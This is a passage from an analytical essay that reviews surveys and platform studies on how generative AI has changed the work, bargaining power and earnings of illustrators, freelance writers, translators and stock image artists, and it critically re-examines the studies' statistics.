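For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 artists between October 2025 and January 2026, including illustrators, graphic designers and tattoo artists. They recruited 35 through flyers at a professional convention and through artists they trusted. The other 343 came from social media and had to provide evidence that they were professionals, such as a portfolio. Three-quarters of those who answered the question made their living mainly from art, and more than half lived in the United States.

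Of these artists, 54 percent thought AI had reduced their income, while 43 percent were neutral. Many more, 90 percent, thought it had reduced opportunities to earn income, and 75 percent thought it had reduced job security or the stability of their clientele. Perhaps many had seen colleagues lose work or noticed fewer inquiries before their own earnings fell. Sixty-one percent were negative about the future of their careers, and 17 percent were positive. Some of the optimists believed customers were coming to value handmade art more, and one illustrator and printer said AI art had brought in new customers.

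Fifty-seven percent of respondents said that individual artists had less bargaining power, and 6 percent said they had more. We would expect this if clients can more easily replace one illustrator with another, or with software, but we can't distinguish between the two from the survey. A third of respondents also faced shorter deadlines. Employers were more likely than freelancers' clients to push artists to use AI, and one illustrator reported that publishers enforced rules against AI while advertisers increasingly used it.

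In their work, 85 percent of the artists never used generative AI of any kind, and 92 percent strongly disliked it. A survey by Envato, which sells design templates and AI tools, found almost the opposite. May (2026) reported in *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it* that 58 percent of the survey's 1,033 respondents used AI every day. The surveys covered different professions, but a gap this large probably also reflects whom each one reached. Even in Envato's sample, only one in four reported any financial benefit, so clients may have received most of the savings from AI through lower prices or faster work. More than half of Envato's respondents didn't tell clients that they used AI.

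The most recent figures on illustrators alone come from the Association of Illustrators, a British professional body. In its 2026 survey, 46 percent of the 549 respondents had lost work because a client chose to use AI, as Corrêa de Brito (2026) reported in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*. A Beijing newspaper, 新京报 (2026), published a fuller account in *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会*. The share who had lost work this way was 32 percent a year earlier. More than half of the 2026 respondents had earned less from illustration over the past 12 months, with 22 percent reporting a drop of more than half. Thirty-one percent felt pressure to accept lower fees.

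Among illustrators who knew they had lost work to AI and could say how much money they had lost, more than half had lost at least £2,500 in the past year, and almost a quarter had lost £10,000 or more. The association cautions in its report that AI is only one cause of illustrators' difficulties, along with a weak economy and years of tight creative budgets.

The survey also shows clients using AI to choose ideas, a part of the job that is supposed to be hard to automate. Sixty-two percent of respondents had received AI-made pictures in a client's brief or mood board (a collection of images that shows the intended look), and more than a third had been asked to copy, alter or redraw one. These clients choose an idea with AI's help and hire the illustrator to draw it, the reverse of the earlier book cover example, in which AI did the drawing and the illustrator chose the idea. Cost disease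 can raise the relative price of whatever work remains for people, but that work won't necessarily be the creative part.

Five British creators' organizations published a joint report in January 2026, which Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* describes. According to Publishers Weekly, it reported that 26 percent of the Society of Authors' illustrators and 36 percent of literary translators had seen commissions canceled or redirected. The same percentages had lost work in the society's January 2024 survey, which received 787 responses in total, according to European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024). The joint report probably reused those numbers, so we shouldn't take them as evidence that losses among illustrators had stopped growing.

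### Growing sales and widespread losses

Revenue on Mihuashi could grow while most illustrators elsewhere lost income, partly because the new orders came from people who had rarely bought art before and who commissioned cheap pictures of characters for their own use. A British illustrator who loses a publisher's book cover can't replace that income with orders like these, at least not at British rates. Even in China, an artist known for detailed commercial work might not want such orders.

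The artists who gained may also have been different people from those who lost. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* studies artists working in the same style on Pixiv who were active before an anime image generator launched and did not adopt AI as a main tool. After the launch, the illustrators among them posted significantly fewer pictures. Comic artists cut back less, probably because a comic needs many pictures in a consistent style, which was hard to get from AI.

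The illustrators' pictures also received fewer bookmarks. Illustrators who drew popular characters that AI users favored, such as Pokémon, reduced their posting the most, and the more exposed illustrators began to draw characters from a wider range of series. Posts and bookmarks help illustrators find clients, though they aren't income themselves. On Chinese commission sites, artists with more followers can generally charge more, so an artist who loses attention can lose money even before losing any orders.

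The surveys probably exaggerate how common losses are, because illustrators hurt by AI have more reason to answer. The invitation to the Association of Illustrators' 2026 survey, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, said that some illustrators were already seeing lower fees and shorter deadlines, and that it was important for decision-makers to understand this. Jiang and colleagues warn that describing their survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace may have attracted artists with strong negative views.

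PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that about 600 of the 3,000 members of Britain's Association of Photographers responded to a survey. About 350 of them, or 58 percent, had lost work. The share of all members who had lost work would be 12 percent if none of the other 2,400 had, and 92 percent if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but we can't determine the true share from the survey alone.

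A survey's results also depend on who responds. In the Association of Illustrators' survey, 60 percent of respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalized group had lost work to AI, compared with 36 percent of the others. The overall figure was 46 percent, so about two in five respondents must have belonged to the first group. If only one in five British illustrators did, the overall figure would drop to 41 percent, which is still a large share of the profession.

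People can also lose work without earning less. The photographers reported that their income rose by 10 percent in a year, even though commissions were falling. Some may have replaced a lost job with a better-paid one, or a few high earners may have pulled up the average. If a survey records only whether someone has ever lost a job to AI, a photographer who lost one small assignment counts the same as one who lost every client.

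Much commissioned work never appears in a platform's records. Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026), in *But Can You Draw It Live?*, interviewed 17 people from the Chinese community that buys and sells anime-style commissions. Its members use the platform Mihuashi, but they also arrange commissions directly on social media such as Weibo and Xiaohongshu. If customers moved from private messages to Mihuashi, its revenue would grow even if artists as a whole earned no more. Job posts for graphic work on general freelance sites also leave out privately arranged commissions. When a customer makes a picture with AI instead of hiring anyone, no platform records the lost order.

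By the time of these interviews, the community strongly discouraged AI. Customers still commissioned people because they valued the effort and the conversation with the artist, and they paid more for work they believed was human-made. This makes it hard for artists to profit openly from AI in the way Zhang and colleagues recommend. It also rewards artists who secretly use AI and charge hand-drawn prices, so suspicion has spread.

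Some disputes over whether an artist used AI now end in a public drawing bet. The accused artist draws a new picture on a livestream to the accuser's specifications, often with money at stake, and community members vote on whether the disputed work was made without AI. The bet can show that the artist can draw, but not how the earlier picture was made. Most of the bets interviewees described were canceled or won by the accuser. Several artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey also worried about having to prove their innocence. One now records the making of most pieces, despite never having been accused.

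## Freelancers on online platforms

General freelance sites such as Upwork and Freelancer.com serve clients ranging from individuals to large companies, and their freelancers include translators and programmers as well as artists. A client usually posts a job, freelancers bid for it, and the client picks one. Because the sites record these steps, researchers can compare many kinds of work, including writing, which the Mihuashi data don't cover. Job posts show how much help clients want, and contracts show which freelancers get the work.

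### Fewer posts for writing, and perhaps for images

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, studied job posts on a large, unnamed international site. An earlier draft (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) describes the data as 1.2 million fixed-price posts from July 2021 to July 2023. Software grouped the posts by the skills that clients tended to request together, which put ghostwriting and proofreading in a writing cluster. The comparison group was data entry, audio services and video services, which the researchers considered manual work that a language model could do little to speed up.

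In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, job posts for writing and coding fell by 21 percent relative to the comparison group. Posts for writing fell by 30 percent, those for software and web development by 21 percent, and those for engineering by 10 percent. Posts for image work fell by 17 percent in the year after image generators opened to the public, and posts for graphic design and 3D modeling fell by similar amounts.

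The comparison group is odd for a study of creative work because it includes sound design and video editing, which are creative jobs too. Data entry is also a doubtful choice, since its posts fell about as much as those for engineering. A rough check using the draft's averages suggests that writers lost work under either comparison, with writing posts falling about 22 percent relative to data entry alone and about 34 percent relative to audio and video alone.

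The result for images is less certain. Graphic design's share of all posts rose from 22.2 to 24.3 percent. For every 100 posts in the comparison group, there were 182 for graphic design before the image generators came out and 180 afterward, a fall of 1 percent. The same calculation for writing gives a fall of 29 percent, close to the published figure. One reason the 1 percent fall differs from the published result for images is that the main analysis gives each of 61 countries equal weight, so a few lost design jobs in a small country can count as much as hundreds in the United States. Demirci and colleagues report that their findings hold when they combine the countries, so part of the difference remains unexplained.

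They also found that the remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and better paid. In the draft, the same employers' maximum budgets rose by 5.7 percent relative to the comparison group, while the number of skills they asked for rose by only 0.5 percent. The average budget can rise even if no freelancer is paid more for the same work. Suppose a company posts five $50 blog articles and five $200 brochures, then starts writing two of the articles with ChatGPT. Its average budget rises from $125 to $144, although it still pays $50 for an article and spends $100 less in total. If the 5.7 percent increase applied to all employers, the 21 percent fall in posts would still leave freelancers competing for roughly a sixth less money.

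### Short jobs, novices and extra bidders

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, separated writing from programming more clearly. They sorted more than 3 million job posts from an unnamed American freelancing platform into 116 narrow kinds of work. They called work substitutable if a non-expert with ChatGPT could do it about as well as a professional, and complementary if it still took an expert but ChatGPT could at least halve the time. The 12 substitutable kinds were mostly writing and translation, while the complementary kinds were mostly programming.

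After ChatGPT's release, job posts for substitutable work fell by 24 percent relative to posts for work that ChatGPT couldn't help with much. Part of that gap came from a 17 percent rise in the latter. The paper reports that posts for substitutable work fell by 7 percent, but it gets that number by subtracting one percentage from the other. Its estimates imply a fall of about 11 percent.

The losses varied widely by type of work. Job posts for "about us" pages fell by 59 percent and those for blog articles by 20 percent, while fiction writing, editing and scripts for explainer videos showed no significant decline. Teutloff and colleagues advise caution with these figures, because some kinds of work may already have been following their own trends. The decline was concentrated in jobs that clients expected to last three weeks or less. This fits with Upwork's own data, which showed AI replacing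 simple, repetitive work, according to Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025).

When clients post a job on the site, they can say that they would hire an inexperienced freelancer at a low rate. Such posts fell by about 15 percent in the complementary group. If AI let novices do nearly as well as experts and clients knew it, we would expect these posts to increase. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that companies no longer need to hire outside novices because their own junior staff now do this work with AI. But this finding is mainly about programming. In writing and translation, the decline was about the same whatever level of experience the client wanted.

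Teutloff and colleagues found no significant change in the budgets for substitutable work, though their best estimate is a fall of about 12 percent. Demirci and colleagues' data show a small rise in pay. Together, these results provide no good evidence that the remaining writing jobs pay better.

Freelancers faced more competition for each job across the studies. In Teutloff and colleagues' data, applicants per post rose by 22 percent for substitutable work because the number of posts fell faster than the number of applicants. If each job goes to one person, an application's chance of success falls by about 18 percent. Freelancers then have to write more unpaid proposals to win the same amount of work.

 

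*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, which leaves image work out of its main analysis, shows the same pattern. It classes about 85 percent of its markets as more exposed to language models. Compared with the rest, those markets had about 20 percent fewer posts, 15 percent fewer bids and 15 percent more bids per job, once we convert the estimates from logarithms. The value of completed work fell by 27 to 29 percent, depending on whether we use the estimate in the paper's table or its text. These figures combine writing with programming. They are also weaker confirmation than results from a different site would be, because both teams probably used the same one. Liu, Xu and their co-authors describe about 2,700 skill tags, almost the same number as Demirci and colleagues.

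Liu and co-authors also followed individual freelancers and found that many moved toward programming after ChatGPT made it easier to learn. Those with better ratings and higher earnings per bid were the most likely to move. A good writer who switches to programming jobs leaves the writing market but doesn't necessarily earn less.

That may help explain why total earnings and contracts on a large freelance site held steady after ChatGPT's release, a finding Knowledge at Wharton reports from research by Shun Yiu, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans. Demand for copywriting and translation shrank, and freelancers in those fields were more likely to switch to entirely new kinds of work. Established freelancers submitted 51 to 62 percent fewer bids, but ordinary turnover probably accounts for some of that drop, since many people try freelancing briefly and quit.

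### Contracts and earnings on Upwork

Job posts can't show how much any one freelancer lost. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers month by month from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers in less affected occupations, and did the same for designers, image editors and artists. Both affected groups did creative work, and neither included programmers.

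After ChatGPT's release, writers' monthly jobs fell by 2 percent and their earnings by 5.2 percent. After image generators arrived, designers' and artists' monthly jobs fell by 2.1 percent and their earnings by 5.2 percent. The result for designers rests on only four months of earlier data, because the "after" period begins in April 2022, before most people could use the new tools.

The 2 percent estimate is probably far too low. A writer's chance of starting any new job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, which Hui and colleagues describe as about a tenth of its usual level. Writers who did find work had 4.7 percent fewer jobs. Together, these imply about 14 percent fewer jobs overall. The estimates differ because the researchers transformed the number of jobs with a function that behaves like a logarithm. Changes in the transformed number approximate percentage changes only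 when the number of jobs is large, and most freelancers in the data had no new job in a typical month. A loss of about 14 percent would also fit better with the large declines in job posts.

Hui and colleagues then asked whether a good record protected freelancers, measuring it by past jobs and earnings, the skill level of earlier work, success rates, hourly rates and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge. None of these clearly helped. Most of the estimates point to larger losses for better freelancers, although many of the estimates could be due to chance, and Hui and colleagues call this evidence "suggestive." INFORMS, the paper's publisher, is much more confident in its announcement, *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), that top performers were hit hardest.

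The announcement quotes Hui as saying that each additional 1 percent of past earnings reduced a freelancer's job opportunities by a further 0.5 percent. Taken literally, this means that someone who had earned 10 percent more than a colleague would lose an extra 5 percent of their jobs, which is hard to reconcile with an average loss of 2 percent. The estimate probably refers to a one-unit increase in the logarithm of earnings. In that case, the percentage of jobs lost would be about one point higher for a writer who had earned ten times as much as another.

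Even that difference may not mean that good writers lost a larger fraction of their work. Freelancers who rarely get hired have few jobs to lose, so this kind of analysis shows a bigger decline among busy freelancers even when everyone loses the same percentage of their work. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* interprets the pattern as AI "leveling the playing field," with weaker freelancers using it to approach the quality of stronger ones. That is plausible, but the researchers couldn't observe who used AI or how good the work was.

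### What a strong profile is worth

The longest study so far, Siddiq and Zhang's *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (2026), covers more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Siddiq and Zhang collected the profiles of 49,610 Upwork freelancers and their 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026 to find out whether clients had begun to choose freelancers less by their records and more by price, as the theory of commoditization predicts. UCLA Anderson Review summarizes the study in *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI*.

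For each quarter, they built a statistical model that predicts how many contracts a freelancer gets. It uses the freelancer's description of their skills, their education and past employment, their Upwork reputation, and their posted hourly rate. Software converts the written parts of a profile into lists of numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, so the researchers didn't have to decide in advance which words matter.

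Siddiq and Zhang then divided the credit for each prediction among the four kinds of information using Shapley values, a method from game theory. Suppose the average freelancer gets 10 contracts, and a model predicts 14 for Ana from her profile alone, 11 from her price alone and 13 from both. Adding the profile first raises the prediction by 4, and adding the price then lowers it by 1. In the other order, the price raises it by 1 and the profile by 2. Averaging the two orders gives the profile credit for 3 contracts and the price credit for none. They did the same with all four kinds of information, which can be added in 24 orders.

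The study measures AI exposure as the share of an occupation's tasks for which a language model alone could cut the time needed by at least half. Translation scored highest, at 0.8. Among creative jobs, creative writing came next at 0.67, then most other writing at 0.62. Illustration scored 0.05, and graphic design and audio production scored zero. Most software development also scored 0.05, so programmers have little influence on the results for highly exposed work. The study is mainly about people who work with text, though customer service and online research also scored high. It doesn't show that designers are safe, because the scores ignore image generators. If those tools have also made clients less interested in designers' track records, comparing writers with designers understates the change for writers.

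After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed category fell by 7 percent relative to an unexposed one. The contribution of the three kinds of profile information fell by 7.8 percent, and the contribution of price rose by 1.1 percent. In the last four quarters, the corresponding falls were 9.6 percent for contracts and 10.1 percent for profile information, and the rise for price was 1.8 percent.

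These percentages refer to predicted contracts, and as Siddiq and Zhang point out, they have to add up to roughly the 7 percent fall in demand. They don't show that profiles became 7.8 percent less important to clients, although UCLA Anderson Review describes them that way. The text of a profile also reveals the freelancer's occupation. If clients stop hiring translators, the word "translator" predicts fewer contracts, and the profile's contribution falls even if the remaining clients care about a translator's reputation as much as ever.

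Siddiq and Zhang therefore ran two more direct tests. They split freelancers in half by how much their profiles had raised predicted demand before ChatGPT, and separately by hourly rate. In the most exposed category, the advantage of strong profiles shrank by 6.2 percent relative to an unexposed category, and by 10.3 percent in the last four quarters. Demand also shifted from higher-priced to lower-priced freelancers, by 3.2 percent over the whole period and 7.9 percent in the last four quarters.

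The gap can shrink without the freelancers at the bottom gaining. If the halves are about equally common in every category, we can estimate what happened to each group by combining the gaps with the average fall in demand.

| Freelancers in the most exposed category | Change in demand since ChatGPT | Change in the last four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| All | −7% | −10% |
| Stronger profiles | −10% | −14% |
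| Weaker profiles | −4% | −5% |
| Higher hourly rates | −8% | −13% |
| Lower hourly rates | −5% | −6% |

All the changes are relative to freelancers in an unexposed category. Cheaper freelancers also lost, though less than expensive ones. UCLA Anderson Review incorrectly reports a 7.9 percent increase in contracts won by less expensive workers. That figure is the amount by which the gap between the two groups narrowed.

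The shrinking advantage of strong profiles may be partly an illusion, for the same reason as in Hui and colleagues' study. Siddiq and Zhang measure demand as the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts. If a strong freelancer gets 10 contracts every quarter and a weak one gets a single contract every other quarter, the estimates in the table would take the strong freelancer to about 8.9 contracts a quarter and the weak one from 0.5 to about 0.44. Each would lose 11 or 12 percent of their contracts, so the strong freelancer's proportional advantage would be as large as before.

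The price test is less vulnerable to this problem, because expensive and cheap freelancers started out with more similar numbers of contracts. But its result is statistically weaker. The shift toward cheaper freelancers is distinguishable from zero only in the last four quarters. Siddiq and Zhang also shuffled the exposure scores among the job categories 2,000 times to see how often chance would produce effects as large as the observed ones. For the last four quarters, 17 percent of the shuffles produced an effect that large for profiles, and 12 percent did for price. Only 0.5 percent produced both effects together, which is better evidence that something changed.

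### More equal, but with less work

The platform data for writers and translators partly fit the predictions for AI as a tool and partly fit those for AI as a rival. Strong freelancers seem to have lost at least as much as weak ones, which suggests that AI is a tool, but job posts and bids have both fallen, which suggests that it is a rival. AI is probably acting as both, helping some freelancers write better while clients use it instead of hiring anyone.

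When demand falls, weaker writers can keep the same number of contracts only if the gap between them and stronger writers narrows a great deal. Suppose a strong writer gets 12 contracts and a weak one gets 6, and demand falls by 20 percent. The weak writer can keep all 6 only if the strong one drops to 8.4, which would cut the strong writer's lead from 100 percent to 40 percent. The narrowing in Siddiq and Zhang's data is much smaller.

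None of these studies reports the share of income going to the top 1 percent of writers or designers, so they test the superstar forecast only indirectly. Reputation on Upwork also differs from fame. A client may trust a copywriter with a hundred good reviews but doesn't discuss the copywriter's work with friends, as fans do with a singer's. Adler's account of stardom therefore implies that good ratings give a copywriter little protection from AI, though fame might still protect a novelist well.

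Missing freelancers could bias the results in either direction. Hui and colleagues saw only accounts that were still visible in April 2023, and Siddiq and Zhang only those visible in March 2026. If many weak writers had closed their accounts, the remaining weak writers would look more successful than the whole group was, and the gap would seem to narrow. If the best writers had left for private clients, the results might understate the losses at the top.

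Siddiq and Zhang could reconstruct reputations quarter by quarter, but they also had to use each freelancer's description and hourly rate from March 2026 for the whole period. A writer who cut their rate in 2024 to keep getting work therefore counts as low-priced from 2021 onward. This is unlikely to have changed the ranking much, because they show that posted rates in 2026 closely matched what freelancers had charged before ChatGPT.

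Other events are harder to rule out for the earlier studies. Interest rates rose quickly in 2022 and 2023, and companies may have cut spending on blog articles sooner than spending on data entry. A site can also change its fees or advertising in ways that favor some kinds of work. The effects in Siddiq and Zhang's data kept growing until 2026, so a temporary slump probably doesn't explain all of the decline. Like the Mihuashi data, none of these data sets covers work that freelancers find elsewhere.

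Freelancers who use AI themselves also face pressure to lower their prices. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, most of whom used generative AI. Most of those users expected it to shrink their market but thought it would mainly replace other people. The paper concludes that when clients use the same tools, they start to base the price on the shorter working time. The illustrator in the earlier book cover example would then earn $280 a cover instead of $1,000, and would need more than three times as many commissions to earn the same income.

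## Stock images

Unlike freelancers, artists who sell stock images work without an order from a client. AI can therefore fill a stock library with pictures that no client ordered. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* describes a similar effect for books.

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a large, unnamed marketplace that holds almost half a billion images and videos. In December 2022, the marketplace announced that artists could sell AI images if they labeled them, and the change took effect about six months later. Artists have little to gain from hiding their use of AI, because every image sells at the same price, and those who are caught can lose their account and all their images.

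Buyers on this marketplace pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, and the artist receives 33 percent of the price per image. If a $30 plan covers 10 images, the artist gets about $1 for each one the buyer uses. A photographer whose picture is worth ten times as much to the buyer still gets about $1, so better photographers can't charge the premium that better sellers earn in Rosen's model. They can earn more only by selling more images.

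One stock image could serve thousands of buyers, but most buyers want a picture that nobody else has used, partly because fresh images help a web page rank higher in search results. Goldberg and Lam think most images that sell do so only once, and 73 percent of the images in their data had never sold.

The fixed price also changes how cost disease works. A photographer who hires models has to pay them more as wages rise elsewhere, but can't charge buyers more to cover it. As a result, photographers stop making pictures that are expensive to produce, rather than raising their prices.

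### Tennis balls and Starbucks

The marketplace barred AI images that feature real brands or are meant for news stories, mainly because of copyright concerns. Goldberg and Lam used this rule to create a comparison group. They treated each search keyword as a small market and collected 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists under 1,841 keywords. Of those keywords, 395 were brands such as Starbucks and Chanel, which were closed to AI images, and the rest were subjects such as "tennis ball."

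Brand pictures are a somewhat odd comparison group because, before the change, 82 percent of new ones sold, compared with 24 percent of new pictures in the other markets. But difference-in-differences depends on trends rather than levels, and the two groups moved similarly before December 2022.

A bigger worry is that artists may have switched from photographing tennis balls to photographing Starbucks cafés, which would make the estimated losses too large. Goldberg and Lam gave more weight to brand markets whose pictures looked least like those in the markets open to AI. The estimated fall in the number of non-AI images that artists uploaded then shrank from 20 percent to 13 percent, and the estimated fall in the number of artists uploading them from 22 percent to 17 percent.

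The timing is also puzzling, because more than half of the eventual decline in uploads of non-AI images came before AI images arrived in large numbers. These uploads fell by 14 percent in the six months after the announcement. Goldberg and Lam suggest that some artists left because they disliked the policy. They found artists complaining about AI on contributors' forums, but none announcing that they were quitting. Sales of non-AI images fit the expected pattern better, falling 13 percent after the announcement and 32 percent once AI images were on sale.

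Artists sometimes hold back work even when they haven't lost buyers. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, studied DeviantArt, an art-sharing site that launched an image generator in November 2022. For the first two days, the site included members' art in the training data unless they opted out. Digital artists who didn't use AI then posted 21 percent fewer works a month, compared with people who made jewelry, dolls and other crafts. They did not post less on Instagram, so they were probably making as much art as before.

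Lin also describes research on a stock image site that released 25,000 pictures for AI research. Photographers whose work was in the collection reduced their uploads by 40 percent. Similar fears may have discouraged artists on Goldberg and Lam's marketplace. However, anyone who stopped uploading altogether would also have reduced the supply of brand pictures, so the comparison would cancel out that part of the decline.

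### Sales per image and per artist

Newer estimates appear in the Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026), an announcement of Goldberg's May 2026 talk at Northwestern University. After AI images entered the market, artists uploaded 136 percent more images, the number of active artists rose by 47 percent and total sales rose by 82 percent. But artists uploaded 15 percent fewer non-AI images, sales of those images fell by 28 percent and the number of active non-AI artists fell by 29 percent.

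The table shows these estimates as rough averages, with each quantity set to 100 before AI. The AI column is the total minus the non-AI figure, which is approximate because estimates averaged over many small markets don't have to add up exactly.

| | Before AI | After, everyone | After, non-AI | After, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images | 100 | 236 | 85 | 151 |
| Active artists | 100 | 147 | 71 | 76 |
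| Sales | 100 | 182 | 72 | 110 |
| Sales per image | 1 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Sales per artist | 1 | 1.24 | 1.01 | 1.45 |

Sales were diluted, falling by about a quarter per image, but sales per active artist rose by about a quarter because each artist uploaded many more images. Since the fee per image is fixed, income from the site per image and per artist should have changed by roughly the same percentages if subscribers kept images for as long as before.

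The remaining non-AI artists each sold about as many images as the average artist did before AI, but they uploaded about 20 percent more. If each image took as long to make as before, their hourly pay fell by about 15 percent. Artists who used AI appear to have sold 45 percent more images each than the pre-AI average. That figure may be too high, because an artist who uploaded both kinds of image might count only as a non-AI artist.

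Goldberg and Lam's model explains why artists keep adding images even as each one earns less. An artist uploads another picture if it costs less to make than the fee it can expect to earn, which is

fρB/N

where f is the fee for a sale, B is the number of buyers searching, N is the number of images on offer and ρ is the chance that a buyer who looks at the picture wants it. AI raises N, but a larger selection also attracts more buyers, so B rises too.

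Suppose an artist gets $12 when a buyer keeps an image for a year. If a new image has a 24 percent chance of a sale, its expected earnings are $2.88. If sales per image fall by 23 percent, they drop to $2.22. A photograph that costs $2.50 to make is then no longer worth uploading, but an AI picture that costs 50 cents still is. If the new pictures were bad enough, buyers would tire of searching and leave, and total sales would fall, but that had not happened on this marketplace.

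### How firm the averages are

The gain per active artist depends heavily on the version of the study. In the May 2025 draft, the number of artists rose more, by 89 percent, and sales rose less, by 48 percent, so sales per active artist fell by 22 percent. The draft's introduction puts sales growth at 39 percent because it treats a logarithm as a percentage, much as the Mihuashi study did. Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, repeats the 39 percent figure.

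Goldberg and Lam's sales data also had limits. They could see only whether an image had ever sold, so an image that sold 500 times counted the same as one that sold once. In the draft, they assumed that every sale came in the month the artist uploaded the image. When they spread the sales over a longer period, the growth in total sales dropped from 48 percent to 13 percent. The loss for non-AI images stayed at about a third, so the evidence that those images lost sales is much stronger than the evidence that the average seller gained.

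A stable average can also hide losses. Suppose 100 artists sell 1,000 images before AI, and afterward 71 non-AI artists sell 720. Average sales are about 10 images per artist both times. If the 29 who left had sold 10 each, the remaining 71 used to sell 710 images and have lost nothing as a group. But if those who left had sold only 2 each, the remaining artists used to sell 942, and their sales have fallen by about 24 percent.

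The second case is probably closer to the truth. Goldberg told Waikar that the artists who left were probably the weaker ones. Some may have stayed but switched entirely to AI, which would also remove them from the non-AI count.

The averages also don't show whether a few sellers took most of the money, especially since the data count both individuals and companies with many photographers as "artists."

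The draft contains one measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of sellers' percentage shares. Ten equal sellers give 1,000, and a single seller gives 10,000. Goldberg and Lam calculated the index for each keyword from a year of sales. Among all images, it hardly changed from its average of about 1,200. AI sales were therefore spread fairly widely, contrary to the forecast that a few sellers with AI would take over.

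Among non-AI images, the index rose by 539, compared with an average of about 1,400, which is like going from seven equal sellers to five. If 22 percent of the artists had left regardless of how much they sold, the index would have risen by about 390 without any remaining artist selling more. If mostly small sellers left, their departure explains less of the rise, and sales must have shifted toward the leading non-AI artists.

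Even then, those artists may not have become rich, because an artist can dominate a keyword like "tennis ball" with a dozen sales a year. We would need each artist's sales across all keywords to find the share of income that goes to the top 1 percent.

### Quality and variety

To measure quality, Goldberg and Lam used software to turn each image into a list of about a thousand numbers that describe what it shows. They then trained a statistical model on images from before AI to predict which ones would sell. Given one image that sold and one that didn't, the model picks the one that sold about 72 percent of the time.

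According to the 2026 estimates, quality rose by 10 percent overall and by 2 percent among non-AI images. The increase among non-AI images suggests that weaker non-AI artists left, though the remaining artists may also have improved. Both figures come from a model based on buyers' tastes before AI. If buyers have since grown tired of glossy office scenes, for example, the model will still rate those scenes highly.

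To measure variety, the draft takes the average image for each keyword before AI, calculates how far each new image is from it, and then calculates how much those distances vary within a month. Variety rose by about 6 percent on this measure, which can mislead because a thousand nearly identical pictures that look unlike the old ones also make the distances vary more. The 2026 abstract is more cautious about variety, reporting that AI images are heavily bunched together, which may limit their value to buyers.

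If sellers of AI images concentrate on the same kinds of pictures, they compete mostly with each other. In Lin's data from DeviantArt, artists who joined after the generator's launch and used AI posted more work each month but got fewer downloads per work than established artists.

### People and obscure subjects

Goldberg and Lam's draft also compares different kinds of keyword markets. Small markets had fewer than 374 images, the median, before AI. The percentages below are converted from the draft's logarithms.

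| Keyword markets | All images | All sales | Non-AI images | Non-AI artists | Non-AI sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people | +145% | +59% | −17% | −20% | −32% |
| Mostly without people | +87% | +33% | −23% | −24% | −31% |
| Small | +163% | +63% | −13% | −18% | −23% |
| Large | +85% | +35% | −25% | −25% | −38% |

Artists who sell pictures of people need a signed release from anyone recognizable. This requirement complicates the sale of AI images, because a generated face may resemble a real person who never agreed to appear. Goldberg and Lam suggest that the rule helps human photographers set their work apart, and fewer of them left these markets than left others. But sales of non-AI pictures fell just as much in these markets as elsewhere. Sales per remaining non-AI artist fell by about 15 percent in markets for pictures of people and 8 percent in other markets, so if the rule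 helped photographers, it did more to keep them in the market than to maintain their income.

AI images grew fastest in small markets, perhaps because a subject with few buyers rarely justified a photographer's time and travel. Total sales there rose 63 percent, which suggests that buyers had wanted pictures that nobody was making. The draft's estimates show larger losses of non-AI images, artists and sales in big markets, although it describes niche markets as especially at risk of losing human artists.

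It makes sense, then, that human artists have moved toward niches, as the 2026 abstract reports. The illustrators in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* similarly began to draw a wider range of characters. But a niche pays less on a marketplace with fixed prices than it would for an artist who takes commissions. The only photographer with a good picture of a rare beetle can't charge extra for it, and few people need one.

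### What stock companies report

The supply of images has kept growing since Goldberg and Lam's draft. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports that Adobe Stock, one of the largest marketplaces, had 313 million AI images and 342 million others by May 2025. The AI images had accumulated in three years, compared with about twenty for the rest. The growth reportedly led Adobe to limit how many images contributors could submit.

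Adobe (2024) announced that its contributors' earnings were at an all-time high and attributed this partly to growth in the number of new contributors. With more people sharing the money, the average contributor may still have earned less.

Shutterstock's recent results cast doubt on whether the market is still expanding. Shutterstock (2026) reported that revenue from licensing content fell by 17 percent in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, to $165.7 million, mainly because it attracted too few new customers. Goldberg and Lam had thought that buyers were unlikely to generate their own pictures because a marketplace offers them legal safety. Buyers may be more likely to do so now that image generators are better, though customers could also have gone to a competitor.

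Shutterstock's content business includes video, music and 3D models as well as still images, so the 17 percent fall doesn't show how photographers fared compared with composers or filmmakers. Video and music generators pose a similar threat to stock footage and background music, since someone making an advertisement can now describe a scene or a tune instead of searching for one.

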